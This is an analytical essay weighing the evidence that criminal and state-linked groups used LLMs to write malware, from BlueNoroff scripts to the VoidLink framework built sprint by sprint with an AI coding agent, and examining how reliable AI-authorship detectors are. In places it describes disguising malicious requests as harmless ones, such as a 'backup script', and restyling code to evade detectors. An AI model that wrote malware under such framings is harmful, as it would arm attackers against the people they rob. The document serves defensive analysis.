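The malware has lasted, though. Elastic Security Labs' *TCLBANKER* describes a 2026 Trojan that the lab's analysts consider a major update of the Maverick family. It targets 59 Brazilian banking, payment and cryptocurrency sites, and spreads through Outlook as well as WhatsApp. Its loader has many features for avoiding analysis, but the analysts found that these features lacked depth and referred to outdated tools. They couldn't tell whether the developer had used an LLM, but wrote that they "wouldn't be surprised" if so.

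### BlueNoroff's GhostCall and GhostHire

BlueNoroff is the only state-linked attacker among the five. It is a branch of Lazarus, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea, and it steals mainly from the cryptocurrency industry. Kaspersky's *Crypto wasted* describes two BlueNoroff campaigns, which the company had been tracking since April 2025.

In GhostCall, the attackers posed as investors on Telegram and invited executives to a video meeting on a fake Zoom site. The victim saw three other participants and, a few seconds later, an error message with a prompt to install an update, which was malware. In GhostHire, the attackers posed as recruiters and gave programmers a coding test with a deadline of around 30 minutes. The test project downloaded malware when the candidate ran it.

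Many GhostCall victims thought the people on the call were deepfakes. Kaspersky found that the footage showed earlier victims, whom the fake site had secretly recorded through their webcams, so the most convincing part of the deception needed no generative AI.

The group did use AI for still pictures. OpenAI adds a hidden label to images made with ChatGPT, and Kaspersky found such labels, naming the model GPT-4o, in some of the participants' profile pictures. Some of the files were named after a target. The analysts concluded with "medium-high confidence" that the attackers had used AI to enhance people's public profile photos for the fake calls. Because the AI company itself attached the labels, they are the most direct evidence of AI use in any of the five cases, but they concern images rather than code.

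The evidence for AI-written code comes from a single script. Kaspersky found six scripts for stealing data from infected Macs and named the set SilentSiphon. One collects login details for GitHub, Amazon's cloud service and dozens of other tools that programmers use. It contains several comment lines, including one with a checkmark emoji to mark a completed backup. The analysts noted that attackers rarely leave comments, let alone emojis, in malware meant for real attacks. They therefore suggest that BlueNoroff uses generative AI to write scripts of this kind.

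They also assume that the attackers asked for a backup script and didn't mention stealing anything. This is plausible because backing up one's own files and stealing someone else's can take almost the same code, so an LLM would have little reason to refuse. But Kaspersky has no record of such a request, so the assumption is a guess that depends on the earlier guess about AI.

The script is simple compared with the rest of BlueNoroff's malware. Kaspersky identified at least seven separate infection chains in GhostCall. They include implants in several programming languages and a technique, which Kaspersky calls rare and sophisticated on Macs, for running malicious code inside a harmless program. Kaspersky reports no signs of AI in any of these. The Python version of one implant, CosmicDoor, lists three commands that it doesn't implement. Kaspersky had treated unused functions as a sign of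 AI in FunkSec's ransomware, but it draws no such conclusion here.

The article's conclusion goes well beyond its evidence. Kaspersky writes that generative AI has "significantly accelerated" the group's development of malware and that the success rate of its attacks has "demonstrably increased", but gives no development times or success rates. One comment with an emoji can't support either claim, and the AI-made pictures have no bearing on how fast the group writes code.

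Kaspersky's *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (2025), the press release of 28 October, goes even further than the full article. In the article, Kaspersky wrote that AI "will make it easier" for the group to introduce new programming languages. The release states, directly after a sentence about AI speeding up the attackers' work, that they have already introduced them. But BlueNoroff has been switching languages since 2023. By Kaspersky's reconstruction, CosmicDoor went from Go to Rust, then Python and finally Nim, and the company ties none of these changes to AI.

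Kucherin wrote in his March chapter that AI had helped the group streamline development and adapt "across macOS and Windows environments". This is closer to the bold conclusion than to the evidence, because the only code with reported signs of AI is a script for Macs. Kaspersky said in October 2025 that both campaigns were still running. It had found GhostCall infections in nine countries and territories, including Japan, India and France, and GhostHire victims in Japan and Australia.

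### Arkanix

CSO Online's *New Arkanix stealer blends rapid Python harvesting with stealthier C++ payloads* (2026) covered Kaspersky's published findings on Arkanix on 23 February 2026, ten days before Kucherin's chapter came out. Kucherin may have left Arkanix out because he had already finished writing, or because he thought a short-lived criminal product didn't belong in a chapter mostly about APT groups, though he cited other criminals.

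Arkanix's developers offered it to other criminals as a service. They began advertising it on forums in October 2025 and ran a Discord server for customers. Kaspersky's *Arkanix Stealer* describes two versions. The Python version took passwords, cookies and payment details from 22 browsers, along with Telegram data, VPN logins and documents. The C++ version, for "premium" customers, also stole gaming accounts and saved remote-desktop connections. It included an unaltered copy of ChromElevator, a publicly available tool, to get past Chrome's protection of stored data.

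Arkanix's operators ran it much like an ordinary software business. They polled customers about new features and gave an extra hour of premium service to anyone who brought in a new customer.

The signs of AI come from a screenshot, posted on the Discord server, of the C++ version's source code in an editor. Kaspersky pointed to a file called utils.cpp, the code's overall structure, the comments and the large number of debugging messages. The screenshot is useful because compiling C++ code removes the comments from the finished program. But utils.cpp is a common name for a file of helper functions, and elsewhere in the article Kaspersky assumes that the extensive logging in a test version was there to help the developers find faults.

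Kaspersky called these "probable traces" of an LLM and said that its help "might have drastically reduced development time and costs". The cautious wording is fair, since the company didn't know how long the developers had worked on Arkanix or how long they would have needed without an LLM.

G DATA's *Arkanix Stealer* (2025) interprets the same fast development differently. The German security company noticed that the malware's developers had produced versions in two languages in little more than a month, and took this as a hint that they had considerable experience running such schemes. It didn't mention AI. Both explanations could be true, because experienced criminals can use LLMs too, but the speed alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

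Arkanix lasted about two months. Kaspersky first saw its main web address on 9 October. The server was already unreachable when G DATA published its analysis on 1 December, and the customers' control panel and the Discord server disappeared around that time without announcement. The developers had promised a crypter for the end of October but never released it.

Kaspersky connects Arkanix's short life to AI, arguing that cheaper development suits a quick campaign for money better than a long-running one. This may be right, but Arkanix could also have vanished because it attracted too few customers, and Kaspersky has no sales figures. Arkanix is still more relevant to Kucherin's forecast than RevengeHotels, because the signs of AI were in the infostealer's own code. It was also a much newer case than FunkSec.

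### The five cases compared

Security companies often grade their conclusions as low, medium or high confidence. Kaspersky did so in some of these accounts when it judged who was behind an attack, but never when it judged whether AI had written code. The table therefore gives the company's wording instead of a grade.

| Case | Code said to involve AI | Signs reported | Stated confidence | Outcome |
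|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | Parts of the ransomware and two side tools | Placeholder comments, mismatched system commands, unused functions | Analysis "shows" AI use; many parts "seem" machine-written | Last known victim in March 2025; free decryptor in July 2025 |
| RevengeHotels | Much of the first script and the downloader | Clean code, placeholders, comments on almost every action, little obfuscation | "Appears", "seems" | Unknown |
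| Maverick | Certificate decryption and "general code development" | None | A flat statement, softened to "may" for the code as a whole | Major update, TCLBANKER, in 2026 |
| BlueNoroff | One script for stealing login details from Macs | Comments, one with a checkmark emoji | "We suggest" | Both campaigns still running in October 2025 |
| Arkanix | The C++ version of the infostealer | A utils.cpp file, code structure, comments, debugging messages | "Probable" | Gone by about December 2025, after two months |

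## How analysts judge that code was written by AI

Kaspersky had no record of anyone asking an LLM for malicious code in any of the five cases, so its analysts inferred from the code how it was written. Other companies usually have to do the same. In early 2026, IBM's X-Force security team found a script it named Slopoly on an infected server during a ransomware attack. Slopoly, which reports to the attackers' server and runs the commands it gets back, helped them keep their access for more than a week. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* attributes the script to an LLM because it has extensive comments, logging, error handling, accurately named variables and a function it never uses.

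Analysts seldom spell out the reasoning behind such a finding, which goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs leave typical marks in the code they write.
2. This program has those marks.
3. Human malware authors rarely leave them.
4. So an LLM probably wrote this program.

LLMs have coding habits, but these differ between models. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the same 2,869 programming tasks. Claude preferred long, descriptive names, Qwen wrote the shortest programs and ChatGPT commented the least. There is therefore no single "AI style", and heavy commenting fits some models better than others. The habits also depend on the prompt. The researchers told the models to leave out comments in half of the samples, and an attacker can do the same.

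Whether a program looks AI-written depends on which signs the analyst accepts. Kaspersky treated clean, well-organized code as a sign of AI in RevengeHotels, and mismatched, leftover code as one in FunkSec. IBM counted both careful error handling and an unused function as signs. Most programs of any length will match something on a list this broad, so a match is weak evidence unless the analyst chose the list before examining the code.

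IBM's most specific sign that AI wrote Slopoly is a comment that calls it a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid detection, which Slopoly can't do. An LLM could easily have added this exaggeration. But IBM also thinks the attackers made the script with a builder, a tool that may produce copies with different settings and function names, and a human developer might loosely call that polymorphic.

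The premise that people rarely leave comments in malware they write is the least tested. It is plausible because comments help investigators and don't benefit the attacker, but neither IBM nor Kaspersky gives a figure for how often human-written malware contains them. Comments can remain when people copy code from tutorials, reuse open-source tools, or release test versions by accident.

Detection software can learn the opposite rule, treating comments as a sign of a human programmer. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) examined the mistakes of a detector they had trained. The detector attributed a very short human-written function to AI, partly because the function had no comments. It also attributed a heavily commented function by GPT-4 to a human, because the function resembled a programming tutorial.

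A security company could fairly easily estimate how often human-written malicious code matches the checklist by applying it to scripts collected in, say, 2019, before LLMs could write useful programs. Almost every match would be a false alarm. The estimate would be useful, though rough, since programming habits may have changed since then.

### The same comments can mean different things

Even if a feature appears often in AI-written scripts and rarely in human-written ones, the analyst also needs to know what share of scripts are AI-written. As an invented example, suppose heavy commenting appears in 60% of AI-written malicious scripts and 10% of human-written ones, and a laboratory collects 1,000 scripts.

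| | If AI wrote 30% of scripts | If AI wrote 5% of scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Commented scripts by AI | 180 | 30 |
| Commented scripts by humans | 70 | 95 |
| Chance that a commented script is by AI | 72% | 24% |
| Uncommented scripts by AI | 120 | 20 |
| Uncommented scripts by humans | 630 | 855 |
| Chance that an uncommented script is by AI | 16% | 2% |

The comments are equally good evidence in both columns, but the answer changes from "probably AI" to "probably human". To interpret a commented script, analysts first need some idea of how many attackers use LLMs, which is the subject of Kucherin's claim about "standard practice". The reasoning can become circular, because analysts who believe the claim will attribute more scripts to AI, and those attributions will then seem to confirm it.

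Counting the commented scripts doesn't solve the problem. The laboratory would find 250 in the first scenario and 125 in the second. If it reported these as AI-written, it would slightly underestimate the true share in the first scenario (25% instead of 30%) and report two and a half times the true share in the second (12.5% instead of 5%).

Several signs are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. In the 5% scenario, a second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability that AI wrote the code from 24% to about 65%. But comments, logging and clear names aren't independent, because a careful human programmer tends to produce all three. An analyst who counts them separately will become too confident.

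### Why AI use shows up in scripts and careless work

A script is distributed as source text, so its comments, names and layout reach the victim's computer. For a compiled program, a compiler first translates the code into machine instructions, discarding the comments and layout, and often most of the names. IBM expects scripts such as Slopoly to keep containing obvious signs of AI use, but considers compiled malware much harder to judge.

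This affects the evidence for Kucherin's forecast about whole implants. Attackers often write loaders as scripts and compile their implants, so analysts would find more AI-written loaders than AI-written implants even if attackers used LLMs equally for both. RevengeHotels fits this pattern, since the signs of AI were in the scripts at the start of the attack. The C++ version of Arkanix was compiled, so Kaspersky had to judge its source code from the screenshot.

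Style also reveals careless authors more often than careful ones. The American security company Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections with detection rules based partly on tutorial-like comments, numbered steps and emojis. It found 22,331 matching files from the year to February 2026. The company could link only about 1.4% of them to known groups, and it concluded that the overwhelming majority came from unknown or less skilled attackers. This may well be true, but the search would miss skilled groups that removed such comments from their code.

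The absence of signs doesn't show that a human wrote the code. In the invented example, 40% of the AI-written scripts have no heavy commenting. In a real case, analysts first took VoidLink for the work of a team. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) therefore advises analysts to assume by default that AI was involved, even without visible signs. That goes too far, because if signs count as evidence of AI and a lack of signs changes nothing, no program could ever count against the claim that attackers use AI. An analyst who finds no signs should usually leave the question open.

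### Evidence beyond style

If an attacker used a commercial LLM, the best evidence is in the provider's records, which may include the prompts, the replies and the account details. Matching the replies to malware from a victim's machine would show which parts the LLM wrote, and the prompts would show how much the person decided, neither of which analysts can determine from the finished file alone.

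Provider records have gaps, however. An attacker can divide the work between companies, as the operator in the Mexican case did with Claude and GPT-4.1, so that each company sees only part of it. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. Check Point Research saw criminals of all skill levels looking into this, partly to avoid losing their accounts, although many found that commercial models still worked better. A record of an LLM writing malware also doesn't show that anyone used the malware. Outsiders usually see only what the provider chooses to publish, and the provider may want to look vigilant or to play down how often people misuse its product.

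The next best evidence is development files that attackers expose by mistake, such as prompts, plans and chat logs on an unprotected server. Researchers outside the AI company can examine these. In the VoidLink case, the files included detailed specifications, and the recovered source code followed them so closely that Check Point Research had little doubt about how the developer had built it. A plan alone would have been weaker evidence, because the developer might not have followed it. Exposed files may also be incomplete, and an attacker could plant them. The main limitation is that researchers find such files by luck, so nobody can use them to estimate how common it is for attackers to write code with AI.

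Style is the weakest of the three, but some traces in code are much better evidence than others. Arctic Wolf found numbered citation markers inside malicious programs. The Chinese model DeepSeek inserts such markers when it searches the web, and a human programmer would have no reason to type them. They are good evidence that a passage came from DeepSeek, though not that the rest of the program did. File names are less reliable. More than half the files Arctic Wolf chose for manual review had names starting with "deepseek_", but anyone can give a file any name, and those files may not have been typical.

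### What research on detectors has found

Academic researchers have tried to replace analysts' judgment with trained software. They know who or what wrote each code sample, so they can measure how often a detector is wrong. Many report an F1 score, which falls when a detector raises false alarms or misses AI-written code. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing between human and AI scores about 0.5.

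Detectors do extremely well on code that resembles the code they were trained on. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than a million code samples in seven programming languages, including the output of 43 models. The paper's best detector scored 0.99 at separating human from AI-written code. But a detector trained only on general-purpose code scored 0.99 on that kind of code and 0.54 on solutions to competition problems, barely better than guessing.

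SemEval-2026, a research competition, tested this weakness by having entrants train their detectors on programming-contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, then including other languages and kinds of code in the test. Chauhan and Nur's score fell from 0.993 to 0.845, and their detector wrongly flagged 24% of the human-written code as AI-written. The detector from Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), described in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fell from 0.99 to 0.35. It caught 88% of the AI-written samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI-written. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report that a score of 0.70 earned tenth place out of 81.

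Malware is a long way from competition problems, so a detector trained on ordinary code would face at least as large a change.

Detectors also struggle with code written partly by humans and partly by AI. In another part of the competition, they had to distinguish human code, AI code, code by both, and AI code meant to look human. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.69 and did worst on code by both, the category to which most AI-assisted malware would belong.

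#### Editing and disguise

Orel and colleagues also tested AI-written code that imitated human style. They produced some by asking models to write like a human and the rest by training models to do so. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 10% of these samples. The researchers' own detectors, trained on similar examples, caught 92%. Defenders can therefore do well against the kinds of disguise they have trained their detectors on, but attackers may use others.

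*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) describes existing detectors as not robust enough to handle changes as small as renaming variables or adjusting the structure. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) includes the more pessimistic opinion that no single detector can recognize LLM-written code after substantial rewriting. Its researchers knew of no study that had measured how much of such code detectors can find.

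Malware analysts often start with comments, but *LLMSniffer* (2026) describes a detector that removes them before judging the code, because they could mislead it. Comments can be informative in a controlled test, as the work on naming models shows, but they are the easiest part of a program to delete or fake.

#### Naming the model

Some researchers try to identify which LLM wrote a piece of code, assuming that one did. Guo and colleagues collected 91,804 solutions to programming exercises by DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT. Their software identified the right model 92.7% of the time when the code had no comments and 98.4% when it did, compared with 25% by guessing. Its accuracy on Python without comments was 69.7% when it had been trained only on other languages. It also tended to do worse on easy exercises, perhaps because all the models solve those similarly. A short, routine loader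 might be hard to trace for the same reason.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) used 50,000 programs by 20 models to study how to identify which model wrote a program. Their best accuracy was 95.8% among five closely related OpenAI models and 88.5% among all twenty. Accuracy among the five fell only to 90.0% when a tool shortened the names in the code, and removing comments and spacing had nearly the same effect. They found that the models differed most clearly in how data moved through their programs, a trait much harder to see at a glance than signs such as a checkmark emoji.

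These results are impressive, but malware analysts usually face a different question. The software of Tihanyi and colleagues can only choose among its twenty models, so it will pick one of them even if a human or a later model wrote the program. Skurla and colleagues worked on a more realistic version of the problem at SemEval, with ten model families and human authors, and scored 0.40.

A detector can also have high accuracy while missing nearly all AI-written code. In the same task, an early version of Chauhan and Nur's system had an F1 score of only 0.086, yet it was right 88.4% of the time because it labeled nearly every sample human-written and 88.4% of them were.

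#### Compiled programs, newer models and real malware

All of these experiments used source code, so they don't measure how much accuracy falls when an AI-written program is compiled. Analysts therefore can't assume that the 90% figures apply to a compiled implant. Tihanyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces of human programmers' style survived compilation, so detection may still be possible.

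It is also unclear how quickly detectors become outdated. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three specialized detectors on solutions to 18 problems by humans and seven AI tools. Two detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including the human solutions, and the third, GPTZero, did little better than guessing. Djire concludes that detectors probably expire as models change. But all seven tools were old, and one of the detectors, GPT-Sniffer, failed even on code by ChatGPT, which it was designed to recognize. The experiment shows that a detector can fail outside its original test, but it doesn't measure how detectors perform over time.

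Djire also asked general-purpose LLMs to judge the code. GPT-5-mini did best, with F1 scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.95, but its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when Djire told it to consider the code's comments, names and purpose first. The same instruction helped Claude Sonnet 5. These numbers are rough because there were only 18 human solutions, but they are a reason to test an LLM before trusting its judgment of whether AI wrote a suspicious file.

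None of these detector tests used real malware. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) uses real malicious scripts to test how well LLMs can reproduce them, but it doesn't test whether anyone can tell the LLMs' versions from the originals. The LLMs' versions often had quite different text from the originals but still did the same things when the researchers ran them in an isolated environment.

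Security companies have plenty of real malware, but they seldom know who wrote it, so they can't calculate how often their judgements are right. Many files in malware collections have also never been used in an attack. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 gathered 405 samples involving AI in some way, from LLM-written code to fake AI products. It found that most were demonstrations, security tests or submissions by other researchers, and that only 12 had turned up on computers protected by the company's endpoint software.

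### From "likely" to a headline

Companies express uncertainty in words with no agreed meaning. IBM called Slopoly "likely AI-generated" and wrote that its analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM developed the script. The second phrase sounds more certain, but IBM gives no probability for either. Kaspersky used "appears" for RevengeHotels and "probable" for Arkanix. The researchers who examined the fraud service EvilTokens had high confidence that AI had generated its software. A reader can't tell whether "high confidence" at one company is stronger than "strongly suggests" at another, or whether "likely" means 55% or 95%.

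News outlets often drop the qualifications when they repeat the finding. IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) omits "likely" from its headline and opening. CIO Dive reported as fact that criminal gangs "have begun using AI to help them generate malware". The Hacker News (2026) was more careful, reporting "signs" of help from an as yet unidentified LLM.

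Journalists aren't the only ones who drop the qualification. IBM does too when it writes of "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly" and uses "AI-enhanced ransomware attacks" in the title of its article. Kaspersky did something similar with RevengeHotels, describing the attacks in a headline as "leveraging LLMs".

IBM uploaded a redacted copy of Slopoly to VirusTotal, so other analysts can examine the script and decide whether the signs of AI authorship are convincing.

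## Whether AI can build a whole implant, and what skill it still takes

Kucherin writes that LLMs can generate "substantial portions, or even the entirety, of a malicious implant". He also writes, in a passage on rootkits, that generative AI "lowers the technical barrier to developing such components" and that people need less expertise to experiment with them.

Either claim could be true without the other. An LLM might write whole implants only for experts, or it might help beginners write loaders but never build a whole implant.

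One well-documented program is enough to show that an LLM can write a whole implant. Showing that people need less expertise to build one requires comparing what they can do with and without an LLM.

### VoidLink

The best evidence for the claim about whole implants comes from Check Point, an Israeli competitor of Kaspersky. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) appeared on 20 January, six weeks before Kucherin's chapter, which doesn't mention it.

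VoidLink is a framework for attacking Linux machines. It consists of an implant, the server software an operator uses to control it, and more than 30 modules for use after a break-in. Some explore a victim's cloud services and containers, the isolated packages that companies use to run applications on shared servers. VoidLink also has two kinds of rootkit. One is an add-on to the Linux kernel, and the other uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.

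The analysts at first thought an experienced team had built all this. Then they found a folder that the developer had left open to anyone on a server. It contained much of the source code and many planning documents in Chinese. The documents described one team writing the core in the programming language Zig, another writing attack tools in C and a third writing the server software in Go. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, laid out 20 weeks of work, and the documents together covered more than 30.

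But the analysts had watched VoidLink grow much faster than the plan allowed. When they investigated, they concluded that an LLM had written the plan and that the three teams were probably one person.

That person used TRAE SOLO, the paid version of an AI programming assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. TRAE automatically saves files that preserve parts of a user's instructions. The developer had apparently copied those files to the server along with the source code. From them, Check Point Research reconstructed how the work probably went:

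1. The developer gave the model some general aims, a file that probably described the intended architecture, and a small existing body of code.
2. The model turned these into a detailed design, a schedule for the three imaginary teams and a set of coding rules.
3. The schedule divided the work into sprints, short blocks that each end with code that runs and can be tested.
4. The AI agent wrote the code one sprint at a time. The developer tested the result, corrected the specifications and planned the next sprint.

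Ordinary programmers work this way too, and call it spec-driven development.

A test file dated 4 December, one week after the earliest plan, indicates that VoidLink already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 12,500 lines a day, far more than one person could type. The line count comes from the project's own records, and LLMs can fill such records with nonsense. The infostealer Unit 42 examined, for example, logged its useless AI functions as "100% OPERATIONAL". But the analysts also had much of VoidLink's source code, and someone had already submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, so there is other evidence that it was a large working program.

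The usual comparison of one week with 30 weeks is much weaker. Check Point Research wrote in its 29 March digest that VoidLink would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, but that number comes from a schedule an LLM wrote. Nobody timed human programmers on the same job. An LLM asked for a project plan may well overestimate the time needed, because it learned from company plans that allow time for meetings and holidays. VoidLink's development was very fast, but this comparison doesn't show that it was 30 times faster than usual.

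The digest also drops a qualification. In January, the analysts wrote that a single individual "likely" directed the work, but by March they wrote that a single developer had built VoidLink.

#### Repeating the work

Check Point Research also tested its explanation by giving the recovered documents to the standard version of TRAE and telling it to build the framework sprint by sprint. The model gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. The analysts noted that the choice of model still affected the code's quality and style, but that the detailed documents left the model little room for interpretation.

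This experiment is unusually good evidence for this field, where companies usually infer AI use from the comments in a finished file. However, the analysts started from finished specifications, so they repeated the coding but not the design. They were also malware specialists, who would notice the model's mistakes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an LLM can write an implant from good specifications, but has little bearing on whether a beginner could produce those specifications.

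VoidLink's developer also gave the model some code, which it later rewrote completely, and probably a description of the architecture. Check Point Research doesn't know where the developer got them. If the difficult ideas were already in that material, the line count overstates the model's contribution. VoidLink still counts as AI-generated malware because an LLM wrote nearly all the final code.

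A team called Ontinue ADVANCE separately analyzed the compiled implant. SecurityBuzz (2026) compares the two investigations and says the case that AI wrote most of VoidLink is stronger than usual because the plans, sprint notes and source code were exposed.

The January article doesn't describe an attack using VoidLink, so it can't show how well the framework performs against a defended network. But Kucherin's sentence is about what LLMs "can" generate, and VoidLink is enough to prove it. VoidLink already existed when he wrote that sentence, so it's odd that he cited FunkSec and RevengeHotels instead. In his heading he goes further and predicts that attackers will "increasingly" build implants this way, but one case from 2025 isn't enough to support that.

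### What Kaspersky found after March

Since the March chapter, Kaspersky has published at least three investigations in which it reported that attackers used AI. If the company is seeing the forecast about whole implants come true, the evidence should appear in those investigations.

#### Armored Likho

In July 2026, Kaspersky described a previously unknown APT group, which it named Armored Likho, on its research site Securelist. The group was attacking government agencies and electricity companies, with confirmed victims in Russia, Kazakhstan and Brazil. It sent emails with an attached archive that contained either a fake psychological test or a shortcut disguised as an application for humanitarian aid. Either one started a series of small programs that downloaded the Python programming language and then the implant, BusySnake Stealer.

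Kaspersky states flatly in its summary that the group generated the first-stage programs with AI. Its evidence comes from the PowerShell loader that the shortcut starts. The loader's source code has long comments and uses emojis as bullet points, which Kaspersky considers highly unusual for a human malware author. Kaspersky also found the code redundant in places. These are reasonable grounds for suspecting that an LLM wrote the loader, but Kaspersky also lists compiled programs among the first-stage files and doesn't report any signs of AI in those.

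BusySnake is a much larger program than the loader. It steals passwords, browser cookies, documents, Telegram sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, takes screenshots, and can open a tunnel that lets the attackers control the machine. A newer version also runs any Python script they send it. Kaspersky doesn't say that AI wrote any of this. It found that BusySnake has a similar structure to AquilaRAT, a remote access Trojan the group had used before, and that the tunnel does the job of an earlier separate tool. BusySnake therefore looks like a further development of a design the group already had.

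Humans may have had AI help writing BusySnake. The attackers had encrypted it with PyArmor, a tool that protects Python programs from inspection. Kaspersky's analysts removed the protection, but the compiled functions underneath no longer contained comments. The AI-written loader and the apparently human implant may differ mainly in how much of their original text survived.

Kaspersky also found early builds and test versions of the malware in the group's online code repositories. Similar files exposed VoidLink's history, but Securelist doesn't mention any prompts or plans among Armored Likho's files. As in the older RevengeHotels case, there are signs of AI at the start of the attack, but none are reported in the implant.

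#### Operation FlashHole

In October, GReAT published its findings on Operation FlashHole, a spying campaign by Lazarus against at least three South Korean companies. The attackers sent their targets links to fake CVs and portfolios. Gibson (2026) reported in *Lazarus rises again with new threat campaign* that one of the websites showed an AI-generated photograph of a job seeker, and that Kaspersky's researchers believe the attackers also used AI to tailor the sites to their targets.

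None of that is malware code. The campaign did involve new malware, including two previously unknown tools called TouchHub and ClientHub, but Gibson's account doesn't connect AI with either. Fadda (2026), in *FlashHole*, notes that three other components had already appeared in a Lazarus campaign of 2022 and 2023. Fadda takes this to mean that the group keeps investing in its old tools and updating their encryption and obfuscation, rather than starting again.

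The campaign's most advanced feature, the ML-KEM-1024 encryption in an updated Lazarus tool called LPEClient, also does not support the AI explanation. ML-KEM-1024 is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and Kaspersky traced the group's use of it back to at least September 2024. Sojun Ryu, a senior researcher at GReAT, said the campaign suggests that Lazarus is adding AI to its established methods, but that the encryption deserves closer attention. FlashHole is a good example of AI used for deception, but it would be wrong to count it as AI-written malware.

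#### BadVibe

On 19 November 2026, Kaspersky announced that it had discovered BadVibe, which lets attackers control a computer remotely and steal or destroy its data. According to CNews, attackers spread it partly through Telegram and links in YouTube video descriptions and comments, and most known victims are in Russia and Belarus. CNews also reports that BadVibe's developers used AI.

Of the three cases, BadVibe is the closest to Kucherin's forecast, because the statement about AI concerns the program that functions as an implant. But it is unclear from the statement how much of the code an LLM wrote, so BadVibe, like SilkParasite, should be classified as AI-assisted malware for now.

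The name is presumably a play on "vibe coding", which means telling an LLM what a program should do and accepting the result without much checking. This suggests that an LLM wrote a large share of the code, but the name alone doesn't establish how much. Remote control and data theft are also standard features of Trojans that criminals can buy or download, so an LLM would have had plenty of examples to follow.

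#### Konni's backdoor

Two days after its article on VoidLink, Check Point Research published an investigation of Konni, a hacking group linked to North Korea that was targeting software developers. The group used a PowerShell backdoor, an implant that gives attackers continuing access to a machine. The analysts wrote that the backdoor "strongly indicates AI-assisted development", citing its unusually polished structure.

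The backdoor was also heavily obfuscated. The attackers had replaced readable text with sums that the program works out when it runs. In the RevengeHotels case, Kaspersky treated a lack of obfuscation as a sign of AI, so an analyst applying that rule to Konni's script would have taken the obfuscation as evidence that an LLM didn't write it. The attackers probably finished the script, then disguised it with a separate tool. If this is common, many AI-written scripts will look nothing like the tidy examples that analysts have learned to recognize.

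Konni's backdoor is a whole implant, but Check Point Research claims only that AI assisted its development, and the evidence is style.

| Case | Role of the code or material linked to AI | Evidence | Does it show that an LLM wrote a whole implant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoidLink | Implant, control server and modules | Exposed instructions, plans and source code, plus a repeat of the coding | Yes |
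| Armored Likho | Loader | Comments, emojis, redundant code | No |
| Operation FlashHole | Photograph and probably fake websites | Analysts' assessment of the bait | No |
| BadVibe | Malware with an implant's functions | Kaspersky's statement that the developers used AI | Not without knowing how much an LLM wrote |
| Konni | Backdoor | Polished structure | No, only that AI probably assisted |

VoidLink differs from the other cases mostly in how strong the evidence is. An LLM may have written all of BadVibe or Konni's backdoor. But showing that AI-built implants are becoming more common would require more cases documented as well as VoidLink, and Kaspersky's investigations after March don't provide one.

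### Beginners and experts

One argument is that AI helps beginners most. An LLM saves an experienced malware author perhaps a day on a loader they could already write, but it gives a beginner who couldn't write one at all something that may work. On this view, AI's main effect is to open malware writing to people who used to lack the skill for it.

A North Korean group called HexagonalRodent is probably the best example. Tech for Dev's *DPRK Hacking Trends 2026* reports that it targeted more than 2,000 developers of cryptocurrency projects over three months and stole an estimated $12 million. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who discovered the group, was struck by how AI tools had let apparently unsophisticated people run a profitable operation. They used AI for almost every part of it, from the malware to the bait websites.

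If this is right, an LLM can replace a good deal of skill. But Tech for Dev is a second-hand source, and the operation's profit doesn't measure the quality of its code, because cryptocurrency thieves can make a lot of money with a mediocre program if they reach enough people with valuable wallets. HexagonalRodent is also one of several North Korean groups that have been robbing the same industry for years. Its members could presumably draw on experience, contacts and ways of moving stolen money that a teenager with a chatbot doesn't have.

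The opposing view is that AI multiplies the skill a person already has. Somebody has to decide what the implant should do, notice when the model's code does something else, and test the program against real security products. Someone who can't do these things may get 5,000 lines of code that fails and not know why. The FunkSec ransomware partly fits this view. Its author was probably inexperienced and it had serious faults, but it still encrypted some victims' files.

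Check Point Research takes this side in its March digest, which found that most people on criminal forums ask an LLM for malware as if they were typing into a search engine, and get relatively unsophisticated results. VoidLink's developer, by contrast, combined security knowledge with a disciplined way of working. Check Point thinks this combination separates the strong cases from the rest. Trend Micro tested whether LLMs could turn published security reports into malware and similarly found that the process still needed a skilled person.

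#### How skilled was VoidLink's developer?

The digest credits the developer with "deep security knowledge". This may be correct, but it's hard to establish from the program alone. Before LLMs, an analyst could infer an author's ability from the quality of the program, but that inference is much weaker when a model wrote the program, the design documents and the coding rules. The same inference led the analysts to imagine that a whole team had built it.

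The remaining evidence about the developer's skill is the material they supplied at the start and the work the model left to a human, mainly testing and revising the specifications. Choosing a good architecture would suggest real expertise, unless the developer copied it. Leaving source code, plans and instructions in an open folder on a public server points the other way, because it is a basic mistake, although experts make it too. Neither publication identifies the developer or independently describes their experience.

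VoidLink is strong evidence that AI can build a whole implant, but weaker evidence about how much skill its user needs. The argument, often made, that it shows AI helps experts partly assumes that only an expert could have built it.

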